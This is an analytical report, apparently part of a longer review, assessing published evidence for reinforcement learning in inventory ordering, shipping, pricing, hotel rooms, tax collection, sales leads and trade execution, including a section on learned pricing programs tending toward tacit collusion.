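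## Has it cut the cost of inventory and freight?

Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com have all tested learned ordering systems on real stock. The strongest evidence comes from two randomised trials at Amazon, in which these systems raised a measure of profit by 3.5% and 2.7%. Alibaba has the widest deployment but estimates that it saves only about 13.3 million RMB ($1.9 million) a year. In container shipping, the best-known claim is a 2018 forecast that no published result has confirmed.

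### How many to order, and when

An online shop that sells kettles has to decide every few days how many more to buy. The kettles arrive after a delay, called the lead time, and demand may change in the meantime. If the shop orders too few, it runs out, called a stockout, and most shoppers buy elsewhere. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which only 15% to 23% of customers were willing to wait. If the shop orders too many, the spare kettles take up space and tie up money.

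Retailers track the risks of running out of stock and of holding too much. The stockout rate is the share of days that end with nothing left to sell. Turnover time is average stock divided by average daily sales, so a shop that holds 120 kettles and sells 10 a day has a turnover time of 12 days. Retailers can easily improve either measure by letting the other get worse, so a better ordering system has to improve one without harming the other.

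The classical method is the base-stock policy, which sets a target and orders up to it:

$$\text{order} = \max(\text{target} - \text{stock on hand} - \text{stock on the way},\ 0)$$

Suppose the shop orders once a week and the lead time is 5 days. Today's order and the existing stock have to last until next week's order arrives, 12 days from now, and the shop expects to sell 120 kettles by then. The target should be higher than 120 because demand varies. In the simplest textbook version, the chance that the target covers demand should equal b / (b + h), where b is the cost of being one unit short and h is the cost of having one unit left over. If a missed sale loses €3 of margin and a spare kettle costs €0.50 to keep, that chance is 3 / 3.5, or 86%. If demand over the 12 days follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 28 kettles, the target is 150. A shop with 60 kettles on hand and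 20 on the way would order 70.

The base-stock policy is optimal in simple settings, such as when customers wait for late deliveries. When customers leave instead and lead times are long, it can do worse than ordering the same quantity every time.

The policy also depends on a good forecast. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual industrial design as "predict, then optimize". One model forecasts demand, and a separate program turns the forecast into an order. Engineers train the forecasting model for accuracy, so an error of ten kettles may count the same in either direction, although for the shop in the example ten too few costs €30 and ten too many costs €5. An RL system trains on the cost itself, over all the weeks an order affects.

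### Alibaba's network sets a target instead of an order

Alibaba has used RL for part of its ordering since 2020, but the early version was expensive to maintain. Its engineers sorted products into groups and trained a separate model for each, because bestsellers and slow sellers behave differently. Maintaining these models took a dedicated team of scientists, while a team of engineers with one or two scientists could maintain the older predict-then-optimise system. Much of the range therefore stayed on the older system.

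*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, a single neural network for all products. The network outputs a weight for each of five quantities: recent sales, longer-run sales, a short-term forecast, a long-term forecast and a constant. These are combined using the weights to set a target stock level. The base-stock formula then calculates the order by subtracting the stock that Alibaba already has or expects.

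Suppose the shop sold 70 kettles in the past week and 280 in the past four, and expects to sell 84 in the next week and 320 in the next four. If the network sets weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 and a constant of 13, the target is 35 + 28 + 42 + 32 + 13 = 150. With 80 kettles in stock or on the way, the order is 70. With the same weights and 130 kettles, the order is 20.

A network that chose the order directly would have to learn from data to order less when the warehouse is fuller. Until it did, it could order another 70 kettles on top of 130. The weights also let one network serve products with very different sales, because the same weights give a target about a hundred times as high for a product that sells a hundred times as many units.

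Alibaba trains the ordering network in a simulator that replays 90 days of past sales, with estimates for days when a product ran out. A second network learns a value function, which estimates the future cost of each possible order, and the ordering network shifts towards orders with lower estimates. Alibaba weights one percentage point of stockout rate about the same as two days of turnover time.

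This kind of training depends on ten or more settings, such as the size of each learning step, and a poor choice can ruin the policy. Each training attempt takes Alibaba about 24 hours. After ten attempts, the engineers ran a backtest on products from a later period. Without the built-in structure, the stockout rate was 10.1 percentage points higher and turnover time was 6.1 days longer. Xie and colleagues' experiments suggest that the structure helps by keeping total stock within a narrower range during training, so the learner sees each situation more often and estimates its value sooner.

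### Three measurements of different quality

By October 2025, DeepStock was placing the orders for every product that Alibaba itself stocks and sells on Tmall. That is more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million product–warehouse pairs. Alibaba measured the effect at three points during the launch:

| Period | Products | Comparison | Turnover time | Stockout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
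| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | The other 90%, by difference-in-differences | −9.53 days | −0.83% |
| April 2025 | All imported products | Simulation of the old policies | −1 day | No clear change |
| April 2025 | 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old policies | −2 days | No clear change |
| July–August 2025 | All imported products | Same months in 2024 | −20% | No noticeable worsening |

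The July 2024 pilot overstates the gain because Alibaba picked problem products with a lot of room for improvement, and products at their worst tend to recover somewhat under any policy. Difference-in-differences can't correct for that recovery, because the other 90% of products, used for comparison, weren't picked this way.

The April 2025 comparison covers nearly the whole range and is the most useful of the three. Alibaba no longer had a control group, so it simulated what the old policies would have ordered, using that month's real delivery times. The measured gain therefore depends on the old policies, some of which already used RL. The gain was larger on domestic products partly because Alibaba had used a cruder calculation there to cope with the number of products. Fast sellers improved most, and among domestic products, turnover time fell by 4.04 days in the highest sales category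 and by 0.64 days in the lowest.

The year-on-year figure has no control group. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that other factors could explain the change and treat the figure mainly as a sign that the system stays stable after retraining.

### From two days of stock to 13 million RMB

Alibaba used the April comparison to estimate that the new policy reduced its stock by 7%, or 350 million RMB (about $49 million), assuming an average stock worth 5 billion RMB. It estimated that freeing this cash saves about 13.3 million RMB a year in financing costs, which implies an interest rate of 3.8%.

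At the 8% rate used earlier for the hypothetical retailer, the same reduction would save 28 million RMB a year. At 3.8%, it saves at most 133 RMB (about $19) per product per year.

The estimate leaves out savings from using less warehouse space and from discounting or throwing away fewer goods, which could be larger than the saving on capital. It also leaves out the cost of computing and staff. If the system needed ten scientists at 1 million RMB each, their pay would equal three-quarters of the saving. But the extra staff cost may be small, because Alibaba already had a team for the older RL models and one network should be cheaper to maintain than many.

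If a fall of one to two days cuts stock by 7%, average turnover time is roughly 14 to 29 days. The 20% year-on-year fall would then be about three to six days, far more than the one day Alibaba estimated for imported products in April. Other changes between 2024 and 2025 probably explain much of the difference.

### Amazon's trials: less stock, then more

In a live trial at Amazon, Madeka and colleagues randomly assigned 10,000 products to either a learned policy or the existing base-stock policy for 26 weeks. Stock fell by 12%, plus or minus 6 points, under the learned policy, with no statistically significant change in revenue.

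Two more randomised trials followed. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, report them beside a re-analysis of the first, which puts the fall in stock at 15.2%:

| Change against the base-stock policy | Original trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | Not significant |
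| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Sales | Not significant | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Reward | Not significant | +3.5% | +2.7% |

The reward is sales revenue minus the cost of the goods that suppliers deliver, so it is close to gross profit. It leaves out storage and delivery costs.

In the original trial, the new policy ordered 31.1% more units, sold about the same number and ended up with less stock, so most of the extra units can't have arrived. In the simulator Amazon had used for training, every order arrived complete and in one shipment, but real suppliers often send part of an order or split it over several weeks. For the later trials, the engineers trained a model on past purchase orders to imitate these deliveries and added it to the simulator. In a backtest, the resulting policy earned 17.8% more reward than a base-stock policy. In the two live trials, it earned 3.5% and 2.7% more.

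For a retailer that keeps €200 million a year after paying its suppliers, 2.7% would be €5.4 million a year, before the cost of storing and delivering the extra goods.

The second and third trials increased profit by holding more stock, which can pay if it raises sales enough. A hypothetical shop buys kettles for €7 each, sells 1,000 a year at €10 and keeps 100 in stock on average. Raising stock by 11.1% and sales by 3.4%, as in the second trial, would tie up another €78, which costs about €6 a year at 8%. The 34 extra sales a year would add €102 of margin.

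Cutting stock can lose money. A 12% cut frees €84, which is worth less than €7 a year. If the shop loses three sales a year because it holds less stock, it gives up €9 of margin and is worse off, even though its turnover time improves.

Amazon's original trial couldn't rule out a loss of three sales in 1,000, or 0.3%. Even if the products' sales varied by only 30% around what their history predicts, a comparison of two groups of 5,000 products would reliably detect only a change of about 1.7% or more. The trial's finding of "no significant change in revenue" is therefore compatible with a loss larger than the saving on stock. For the same reason, Alibaba's finding of no clear change in stockouts matters as much as its 350 million RMB. A rise in stockouts too small to notice could cost more than 13.3 million RMB a year in lost sales.

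Competition between products may have inflated the gain in the later trials. If the new policy keeps one brand of kettle in stock when another has sold out, the first brand gains customers who would otherwise have bought the other from Amazon. Andaz and colleagues randomised by product and don't report a correction for this.

### Does Amazon's method count as RL?

Amazon's engineers train the ordering policy by replaying each product's history of demand, prices, costs and deliveries. They assume that Amazon's orders don't affect demand or prices. If that is true, they can score any ordering policy on the same recorded history.

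Sales records understate demand when a product is out of stock, so Amazon estimates the missing demand from page views. Suppose 600 people viewed a kettle while it was in stock and 30 of them (5%) bought it. Another 400 viewed it after it sold out. At the same rate, 20 of them would have bought it, so the simulator uses a demand of 50.

Each step of the replay uses simple equations. Next week's stock is this week's stock plus deliveries minus sales, and the reward is calculated from sales and purchases. These equations give the exact effect of adding one kettle to an early order. The extra kettle costs €7. If the shop would otherwise run out in a later week, the kettle sells for €10 and total profit rises by €3. If it never sells, total profit falls by €7. Calculus gives this effect for every order at once and shows how it depends on the network's parameters, which training then adjusts.

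The method needs no random orders in live use, so Amazon avoids the exploration cost that Meta paid when it randomised bids.

Madeka and colleagues call the method model-based RL, but they prove that it reduces the problem to supervised learning. In RL generally, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With this method, the error in scoring a policy shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of products, as in an ordinary prediction problem. According to Maggiar and colleagues, essentially the only setting that needs tuning is the learning rate. Xie and colleagues consider learning the future cost of intermediate situations key to RL, and Amazon's method doesn't do this.

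Amazon's gains therefore count as RL gains if RL is defined by the type of problem, but not if it is defined by the method. They show that optimising directly over many weeks can beat a forecast plus a base-stock formula, but not that a retailer needs a value function to do so.

Alibaba has compared the two approaches only in a backtest. Its value-function method had a stockout rate 2.2 points lower than the best version of Amazon's method, but a turnover time 2.8 days longer. Alibaba counts one point of stockout rate as equal to two days of turnover time, so its method was better overall by the equivalent of about a day and a half. That lead isn't large, and it reflects ten tuning attempts for each method on one company's data. Without the built-in structure, Amazon's method performed much better.

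### JD.com's snack test

JD.com, the Chinese retailer behind MaRCA, tested RL ordering on 331 snack products in September 2025. *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. A neural network first learns to copy good orders that a conventional optimiser calculated for past periods. RL then adjusts the network, rewarding orders that stay close to the optimiser's or do better in simulation.

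JD's managers chose which products to put on the new system, preferring those whose orders staff rarely override. The team compared them with untreated products from the same categories that had similar demand and turnover time. After 30 days, the treated products' turnover time was 5.27 days shorter, they were in stock 2.29% more often, and they cost 29.95% less to hold.

A second analysis compared both groups with September 2024, when JD's existing system managed all the products. Holding costs had risen by 22.05% in the control group and by 3.7% in the treated group, a gap of 18.35 points. The treated products therefore cost about 15% less to hold than if their costs had risen as much as the control group's. This analysis found smaller effects than the first on turnover time, which fell by 4.07 days, and on availability, which rose by 0.47%.

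Together, the two analyses imply that the treated products already cost about 18% less to hold a year before the test, so half of the headline saving predated it. Even the 15% may be too high. JD's own simulation of the same kind of decision predicted a fall in holding cost of only 6.96%, and a live result twice as large as the simulated one is unusual enough to suggest that the groups still differed in other ways.

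The field test compared the whole system with the old one, so it can't show what RL contributed. This can be partly judged from a simulated sales promotion, in which the network that had only learned to copy the optimiser cut total cost by 10.0% compared with JD's existing system. After the RL stage, the saving was 9.9%. It reached 11.2% only after JD ran a second round of RL on a small set of decisions by human experts. Zhao and colleagues at JD explain that the optimiser's recommendations are too cautious for a promotion, and that RL had made the network follow them more closely.

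### Shipping: a forecast without a result

Container lines have a similar problem. Empty containers pile up at ports that import more than they export, while exporters elsewhere need them. A line has to move them weeks before it knows exactly where the demand will be.

In April 2018 the Hong Kong shipping line OOCL announced a partnership with Microsoft to apply deep learning and reinforcement learning to its network. OOCL told Supply Chain Dive that the tools would help it plan and change container routes. According to Microsoft Research Asia's *MSRA and OOCL embrace AI in digital transformation* (2018), OOCL's chief information officer, Steve Siu, expected to save "around USD10 million in operation costs annually".

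The $10 million was a forecast, based on a 15-week project that had just ended. An 18-month research programme on deep learning and RL was still to come, so it isn't clear how much of the saving would have depended on RL. Neither company appears to have published a realised saving since.

Research in simulators did follow. *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Resource Balancing in Complex Logistics*, a 2019 paper on Microsoft's research site, describes RL agents that cooperate to move containers. They clearly beat a conventional optimiser, but only on a simulated ocean service. MSC, another large shipping line, worked with a British university on a prototype for the same task. The project, described in the University of Essex's *Repositioning of empty containers to enable efficient inter-modal transportation*, won an award in 2022, but its gains also come from simulation.

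As at Alibaba, the value of RL here depends on what it replaces. The Essex project aimed to replace manual planning based on the previous day's, week's or month's data. Other shipping lines already have better planning methods. One reported saving $81 million in 2010 with a conventional optimisation system for its empty containers. An RL system there would have to outperform the optimiser, because the savings from replacing manual planning would already have been made.

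Rawat finds that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulator or backtest results, so claims about lorry routes, warehouses and couriers need the same scrutiny.

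## Can it set prices, allocate rooms and collect debts profitably?

The published gains are large, from 4.7% more car sales to 11.8% more hotel revenue, but the tests are weaker than those at Meta or Lyft. Alibaba and a Chinese hotel chain compared products or hotels using learned prices with similar ones, and New York State compared one year's tax collections with the previous year's. Only a car maker ran a large randomised test, and its system ranked sales leads instead of setting prices.

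### Why is a price hard to test?

A shop that tests a price on half its visitors charges people different amounts for the same product at the same time. Customers who find out may stop trusting the shop, and the law may forbid such tests, as it did at Tmall. They are still possible in some cases, and Airbnb ran one on guest fees.

A company can randomise whole products or hotels instead. It has far fewer of those than customers, and they compete with one another.

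Learning by trial and error is also expensive. If a shop pays €150 for each handbag and tries a price of €100, it loses €50 on every sale, and the low price attracts more buyers.

### Tmall's learned prices

*Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an RL system that Alibaba began testing in field experiments in July 2018. The system set each product's price once a day, using the product's recent prices, sales, visitor numbers and customer comments, and the state of similar products. It could choose only prices within the product's past price range.

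Alibaba had no simulator of its market, so its engineers first trained the system on logs of the prices human specialists had set and the results that followed. They then tested it on later logs, counting only the days when the specialists' price was close to the one the system would have chosen. This test can be misleading if the specialists chose those prices because demand was unusual on those days.

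Revenue was a poor reward because it depends mostly on how many people visit the page, so the engineers used revenue or profit per visitor instead. For luxury goods, lower prices clearly went with higher revenue per visitor (the correlation between the two was −0.57). For everyday goods the correlation was only 0.15, so the system learned from the change in revenue per visitor since the day before.

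The first live test covered a clearance sale of 500 luxury products, mainly handbags and clothes, with about ten of each in stock. The system chose a discount every day, in steps of ten percentage points. Managers priced 2,000 similar products by hand. All the products kept their normal prices for 15 days, and then the sale ran for 15 days:

| Average per visitor, rescaled | Learned prices | Managers' prices |
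|---|---|---|
| Revenue before the sale | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Revenue during the sale | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Profit before the sale | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Profit during the sale | 0.16 | −0.04 |

The managers sold below cost to move stock. The learned prices brought in about 38% more revenue per visitor and made a profit. Revenue is measured relative to what the managers' products earned per visitor on the first day of the sale, and profit relative to the size of their loss per visitor that day.

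This result depends on how well Alibaba matched the products, which it paired by brand, category and sales pattern instead of assigning at random. The two groups were almost identical before the sale, but products that sell alike at normal prices may respond differently to a 50% discount. A mismatch could explain the whole result only if it created a gap of 0.20 in profit per visitor, more than three times the normal profit, within two weeks. That seems unlikely, so the learned prices probably did better, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

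The groups also competed for customers. Someone looking for a handbag could buy one that a manager had priced below cost instead of one with a learned price, a choice that would disappear if the system priced everything. Liu and colleagues at Alibaba don't report total profit or the number of items left unsold. Clearing stock was presumably part of the managers' aim, and unsold handbags would still have to be sold later.

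Alibaba then tested learned prices on 1,000 everyday products, against 3,000 similar products priced by managers. It measured the change in revenue per visitor from the same day a year earlier. Before the test, two matched groups under the same pricing policy had scored 1.00 and 0.99. In the test, the products with learned prices scored 5.10, and those priced by managers scored 1.00.

A score five times as high can reflect a small difference in revenue. For example, if revenue per visitor rose from €1.00 to €1.01 over the year on the managers' products, it would have risen from €1.00 to about €1.05 on the products with learned prices, a gain of about 4% over the managers' prices. Alibaba doesn't give the figures needed to work out the actual gain, and the test measured revenue, which can rise while profit falls.

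In a second 30-day period, Alibaba randomly split the 1,000 products between two RL methods. The method that could set any price in the range scored 6.07, and the one that chose among 100 price bands scored 5.03. This was the only randomised comparison in the experiments, and it did not test RL against a manager.

### Five hotels in Shanghai

A hotel can't recover the revenue from a room left empty overnight, so it has to decide how many rooms to discount for early bookers and how many to hold for people who may pay more later. Rawat describes a trial at China Lodging Group, which ran about 2,000 budget hotels, most of them under the Hanting brand.

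The chain sold rooms through five channels, including direct booking, membership and online travel agencies, each with its own discount. The learner set only the average discount, at 10%, 20% or 30%. It didn't allocate rooms to the channels, because managers won't act on an allocation they can't explain.

The system divided the 90 days before each night into ten periods, each with about a tenth of the bookings. The later periods were much shorter because about 70% of bookings arrived in the last three days. The state was the current period and the average revenue per room sold so far, grouped into 11 levels. With three possible discounts, the system had 330 values to learn, few enough to show managers the resulting policy as a table.

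For each combination, the learner averaged what the hotel earned from that point until the night of the stay. It didn't use Lyft's one-step shortcut because every booking period ends on a known date, so the full return is soon visible. The learner chose about one discount in ten at random, staying within one step of the best discount found so far.

A conventional optimiser then turned the discount into a room allocation. Suppose 40 rooms are left and the learner sets an average discount of 20%. Members get 10% off and travel agencies get 30% off. If the hotel prefers to sell through agencies, the optimiser allocates 20 rooms to agencies and 20 to members, because one more room for agencies would push the average above 20%.

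The trial ran from March to June 2015 in five Hanting hotels in Shanghai, drawn at random from ten candidates. The researchers compared each one with a synthetic control built from 271 other hotels in the city:

| Measure | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per available room | +11.80% | .009 |
| Average price of a sold room | +5.93% | .116 |
| Share of rooms sold | +5.15% | .136 |

Revenue per available room is room revenue divided by all available rooms, sold or empty, so it reflects both price and occupancy. The p-value comes from repeating the analysis on other hotels as if they had used the system. Few of those repeats produced a gap as large as the real one, so ordinary variation between hotels probably doesn't explain it.

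The p-value doesn't establish that the learning algorithm caused the gap. With only five hotels, a new office block beside one or a more motivated manager at another could shift the average substantially. The pilot hotels also got extra attention along with the new system, and any careful new procedure might have beaten the old one. Some of the extra guests may have come from the chain's other Shanghai hotels, which would make the company's gain smaller than the gain at the five pilot hotels.

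For a hotel with 100 rooms that earns €25 per available room each night, an 11.8% gain is about €108,000 a year. If half of it came from higher prices, that half would be nearly all profit, while cleaning and commissions would reduce the profit from the other half. The chain adopted the system after the trial, but the effect across 2,000 hotels could be well below 11.8%, since large gains in small trials tend to shrink.

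### New York's tax debts

New York State collects more than $1 billion a year in overdue taxes. By law, its tax department must file a warrant, a public claim on the debtor's property, before it can levy (take money from) a bank account. A warrant brings in no money by itself, so a system that counted only immediate payments would undervalue it.

*Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes the system IBM built for the department. The system uses roughly 200 facts about each debtor, such as past payments and days since the last warrant. The actions include a letter, a phone call, a warrant, a levy, a field visit and doing nothing. The reward is the money collected.

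"Constrained" means that the system must work within limited staff time and about 300 legal and business rules. An ordinary learner picks the best action for each debtor separately, so if a call to a typical debtor brought in $200 and a letter $150, it would call everyone. But a call takes 0.14 staff hours and a letter 0.01, so in 1.4 hours the office could make ten calls worth $2,000 or send 140 letters worth $21,000.

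The IBM system chooses actions for the whole population at once, to collect the most money within the available staff hours. It does this at every round of learning, so its estimate of a warrant's future value also reflects whether staff will be free to follow it with a levy. In one group of 5,255 cases, the system recommended 5,103 warrants. The group included only people with at least one source of money that a levy could reach, although a warrant doesn't require one. This suggests that the system had learned to consider later levies when recommending warrants.

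In off-policy evaluation, the learned policy clearly outperformed the department's past decisions, and its estimated performance improved as learning continued. The department hadn't recorded the probabilities of its past choices, so Abe and colleagues had to estimate those probabilities from the data.

The system went live in December 2009. *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) reports that collections rose by $83 million, or 8.22%, in 2010. It credits the system with $40–50 million of this, because collections had usually grown by 2–4% a year. An IBM press release, *New York State Recovers Millions of Dollars in Tax Debt* (2011), gives the whole $83 million as the amount recovered since deployment, although it adds that growth had doubled.

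With no control group, the estimate depends on the growth assumed for 2010 without the system:

| Assumed growth without the system | Reason to expect it | Gain credited to the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The department's own forecast for 2010, without the system | $83m |
| 2% | Low end of normal growth | $63m |
| 4% | High end of normal growth | $43m |
| 6% | The same growth as in 2009 | $22m |

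Growth might have been low because 2009 had been an unusually good year. A new programme had matched bank accounts with debtors, and the department expected its effect to fade. The department also had trouble replacing staff in 2010. However, the recovering economy might have raised growth.

Other figures support some real improvement. The department issued 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies, while revenue per warrant rose by 22% and revenue per levy by 11%. Dropping the least productive cases would raise these averages by itself, but total revenue from warrants and levies also rose. Some of that money may have been collected earlier rather than being additional, since the system sent difficult cases to field staff sooner, and one year of data isn't enough to tell how much.

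The state paid about $4 million for the project, and IBM had invested about $5 million in the underlying research. Even the lowest estimate in the table would have covered both in the first year, not counting running costs.

In *When Less Is More?*, Yang, Lu and colleagues found that RL for collecting small loans generally worked better when it planned over the whole loan than when it treated each instalment separately. For some borrowers, though, the private lender's original, more intense approach was still more effective.

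### Which sales leads deserve a call?

Car makers also have limited staff time for a long list of leads, people who have shown interest in buying. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system at a Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars, where about 1.5% of leads buy within 30 days. Each day a language model reads sales conversations and customer data, ranks all the leads and passes the top 10,000 to sales staff.

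The model updates once a month on a reward that depends on whether the person bought, how high the model had ranked them and how quickly they bought:

$$R = y \times \frac{1}{\log_2(\text{rank}+1)} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{days}}{30}\right)$$

Here y is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. A lead who was ranked first and bought after six days gives a reward of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the same lead had been ranked 1,000th, the reward would be 0.08.

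The method is closer to a bandit than to multi-step RL, because each lead's reward covers only that lead. It doesn't deliberately explore or correct for which leads got a call. Staff put more effort into highly ranked leads, which makes those people more likely to buy, and the ranking is then rewarded for those sales. The model may therefore partly reinforce its own past choices.

The company ran a test for 160 days, from 26 December 2025 to 4 June 2026, and randomly assigned sales staff in two provinces:

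| | Staff per group | Sales with SalesLoop | Sales with old model | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Province A | 60 | 2,142 | 2,046 | +4.7% | .047 |
| Province B | 80 | 2,653 | 2,441 | +8.7% | .002 |

Together, the SalesLoop groups made 308 more sales, a gain of 6.9%. Zhang gives no revenue figure, but if each car brought in €3,000 after production and selling costs, the extra sales would be worth about €924,000 in just over five months.

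The p-values are probably too low. They come from comparing the two groups' sales week by week, but the company randomised people. A group that happens to contain better salespeople will be ahead every week. If individual totals vary by 30%, chance in the assignment would typically produce a gap of about 1.9 sales per person in Province A, larger than the measured gap of 1.6. Zhang doesn't report how the groups performed before the test.

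The comparison also favoured SalesLoop because the company froze the old model after training it on data from July to September 2025. The new model kept learning, so the test can't separate the value of the RL method from that of fresh data. In an offline test, updating the old model on new data with ordinary supervised learning raised the share of buyers among the top 10,000 leads from 6.37% to 6.61%, while SalesLoop raised it to 7.56%. This suggests that the reward and the ranking method matter more than fresh data, but the company didn't test a regularly updated supervised model live.

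In Province A, SalesLoop was behind by an average of 5.9% for about the first 70 days. Zhang calls this a warm-up and argues that the gains compound because the lead later grew. A frozen model that becomes outdated would produce the same pattern. The offline scores also support this second explanation, because the published figures are identical after one round of updates and after four.

### Whose gain is it?

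A company's profit can rise because it creates more value or because it charges customers more for the same thing. Suppose a hotel with 100 rooms sells 80 a night at €50 and earns €4,000. If it fills four more rooms at the same price, it earns €4,200 and four more guests have a place to sleep. If it instead raises the price to €52.50 and still sells 80 rooms, it also earns €4,200, but the extra €200 comes from the same guests. In the Shanghai trial, price and occupancy rose by similar amounts and neither change was significant, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from each.

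Part of Tmall's gain came from ending below-cost sales that had saved shoppers money. Some of the car maker's extra sales probably came from rival brands. New York State's gain came from debtors, but they owed the money, and people who pay on time benefit when others do too. Fewer warrants and levies also spared some debtors damaged credit or an emptied bank account.

### Can learning price-setters end up colluding?

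Profit and social gain would conflict most sharply if competing learners kept prices high together. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them €7. If both charge €8, each sells 100 a day and makes €100. If both charge €10, each sells 80 and makes €240. If one cuts its price to €9 while the other stays at €10, the cheaper shop sells 150 and makes €300 that day.

A learner that counts only today's profit will cut the price. But if the rival then charges €8 for the next two days and the first shop has to match it, the first shop makes 300 + 100 + 100 = €500 over three days, compared with €720 if it had kept its price at €10. A learner that plans ahead can discover that keeping the price is more profitable, without any communication between the shops.

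Rawat cites *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020), whose simulations produced this behaviour. Simple RL programs repeatedly set prices against each other, with no instruction to cooperate, and settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

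The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At Tmall's pace of one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. Companies could shorten that time by changing prices more often or by training in a simulator, but in a real market, rivals also enter, change their software or run out of stock.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) found that profit margins rose after stations seemed to adopt pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. That fits collusion better than a general improvement in pricing, which should also have helped stations with no rival. But the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, and they couldn't see whether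 it used RL, so the study can't show that RL programs learned to collude.

Regulators have mostly acted against shared software. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its rent-setting product let landlords coordinate by pooling private data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict the use of competitors' recent private data. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. These measures cover shared data or agreements between firms, but they don't clearly cover two shops whose programs learn separately from public prices, which is the case in the simulations.

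## Has it made money in financial trading?

Banks have used RL on clients' orders since at least 2017, but no RL trading system has public evidence as strong as a randomised live test. JPMorgan and Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) don't appear to have published how much theirs saved. The most specific live figure comes from the Nasdaq stock exchange, which credits a learned order type with raising fill rates, the share of what traders want to buy or sell that actually trades, by 20%.

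Trading firms could use RL for three jobs. Execution is buying or selling a large amount at a good price after someone else has decided to trade. Hedging is offsetting the risk of a position the firm already holds. Prediction is betting on where prices will go. Firms have disclosed a little about their use of RL for execution and hedging, and almost nothing about their use of it for prediction.

### The cost of a large order

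Suppose a pension fund decides to buy 100,000 shares when the price is €50.00. Its broker buys them in small pieces over the day, and the price rises:

| Shares | Price | Cost compared with €50.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 bought | €50.05 | €3,000 |
| 30,000 bought | €50.12 | €3,600 |
| 10,000 not bought | €50.40 at the close | €4,000 |
| Total | | €10,600 |

The total is the implementation shortfall, which measures how much worse the fund did than if it had bought everything at the price when it decided to buy. Traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. The order was worth €5 million at the start, so the shortfall is 21.2 basis points, and each basis point saved is worth €500.

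Many brokers instead aim for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades in the share over the period. If the VWAP was €50.10, the broker beat it by about 6 basis points, because the fund paid an average of €50.07 per share. The same order therefore looks like a gain against one benchmark and a loss against the other. A comparison with VWAP also leaves out the 10,000 shares the broker never bought, and a large buyer's own trades push the VWAP up.

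### What the learner decides

Buying quickly pushes the price up, but buying slowly risks the price rising for other reasons. In the usual RL formulation, the state is the time left, the shares left to trade and the order book (the exchange's list of waiting offers to buy and sell). The action is the price, and sometimes the size, of the next order. The reward is the money received or spent compared with a benchmark.

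Suppose a seller has 2,500 shares left and one decision before the deadline. Selling at once costs 6 basis points, measured from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. If the seller asks for a higher price instead, there is a 70% chance that the shares sell at a gain of 2 basis points and a 30% chance that the seller has to sell at the deadline and lose 12. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 2 = 2.2 basis points, which is less than 6, so waiting is better.

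With 10,000 shares left, selling at once might cost 12 basis points, and dumping them later might cost 20. If the chance of a patient sale, which gains 2 basis points, has fallen to 30%, the expected cost of waiting is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 2 = 13.4 basis points, so the seller should sell now.

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, 2006) describes a program that learned rules like these from records of trading in Amazon, Qualcomm and Nvidia shares. The program had two or eight minutes to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares. It began learning from the deadline, when the only choice is to trade whatever is left, and worked backwards one decision at a time to the start.

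In a backtest on six months of data that it hadn't trained on, the program cut trading costs by 27% to 36% compared with a policy that sets one price, waits, and trades whatever is left at the deadline. That is a weak baseline because it can't react to changes in the market. Adding market data such as the gap between buying and selling prices cut costs by up to 13% more. The balance between buy and sell orders predicted costs well, but adding it saved only 0.13% because the best action was the same whatever the balance was.

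### What a replay can't show

A replay of old data can show which waiting offers an order would have used up, but not how other traders would have reacted. If a program offers 10,000 shares where 500 is normal, real sellers may cut their prices to get ahead of it, but in a replay they do what they did on the day. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) explains that historical order books can't supply these reactions and that many RL studies leave them out. The paper uses a simulator with artificial traders that react, but the results then depend on how realistic those traders are.

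Newer execution studies have the same weakness. In *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026), an RL policy cost 2.13 basis points against the price at the start of the order, compared with 5.23 for a VWAP strategy. That would save about $6.5 million across the test's 4,900 simulated orders, which were worth $21 billion. But a VWAP strategy doesn't try to minimise cost against the starting price. The simulator's model of how trades move prices may also explain as little as 2% of the variation in new data (reported R² > 0.02). Low figures are normal for noisy prices, but a saving of 3 basis points depends on that model being right.

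*RL-Exec* (2025) replayed 27 days of bitcoin trading from February 2020. RL beat selling at an even pace by 2 basis points over half an hour and by 23 over two hours. Because the gain grew so much with the time allowed, it probably came more from timing the price than from lowering trading costs, and one month of data can't show whether the timing would work in another month.

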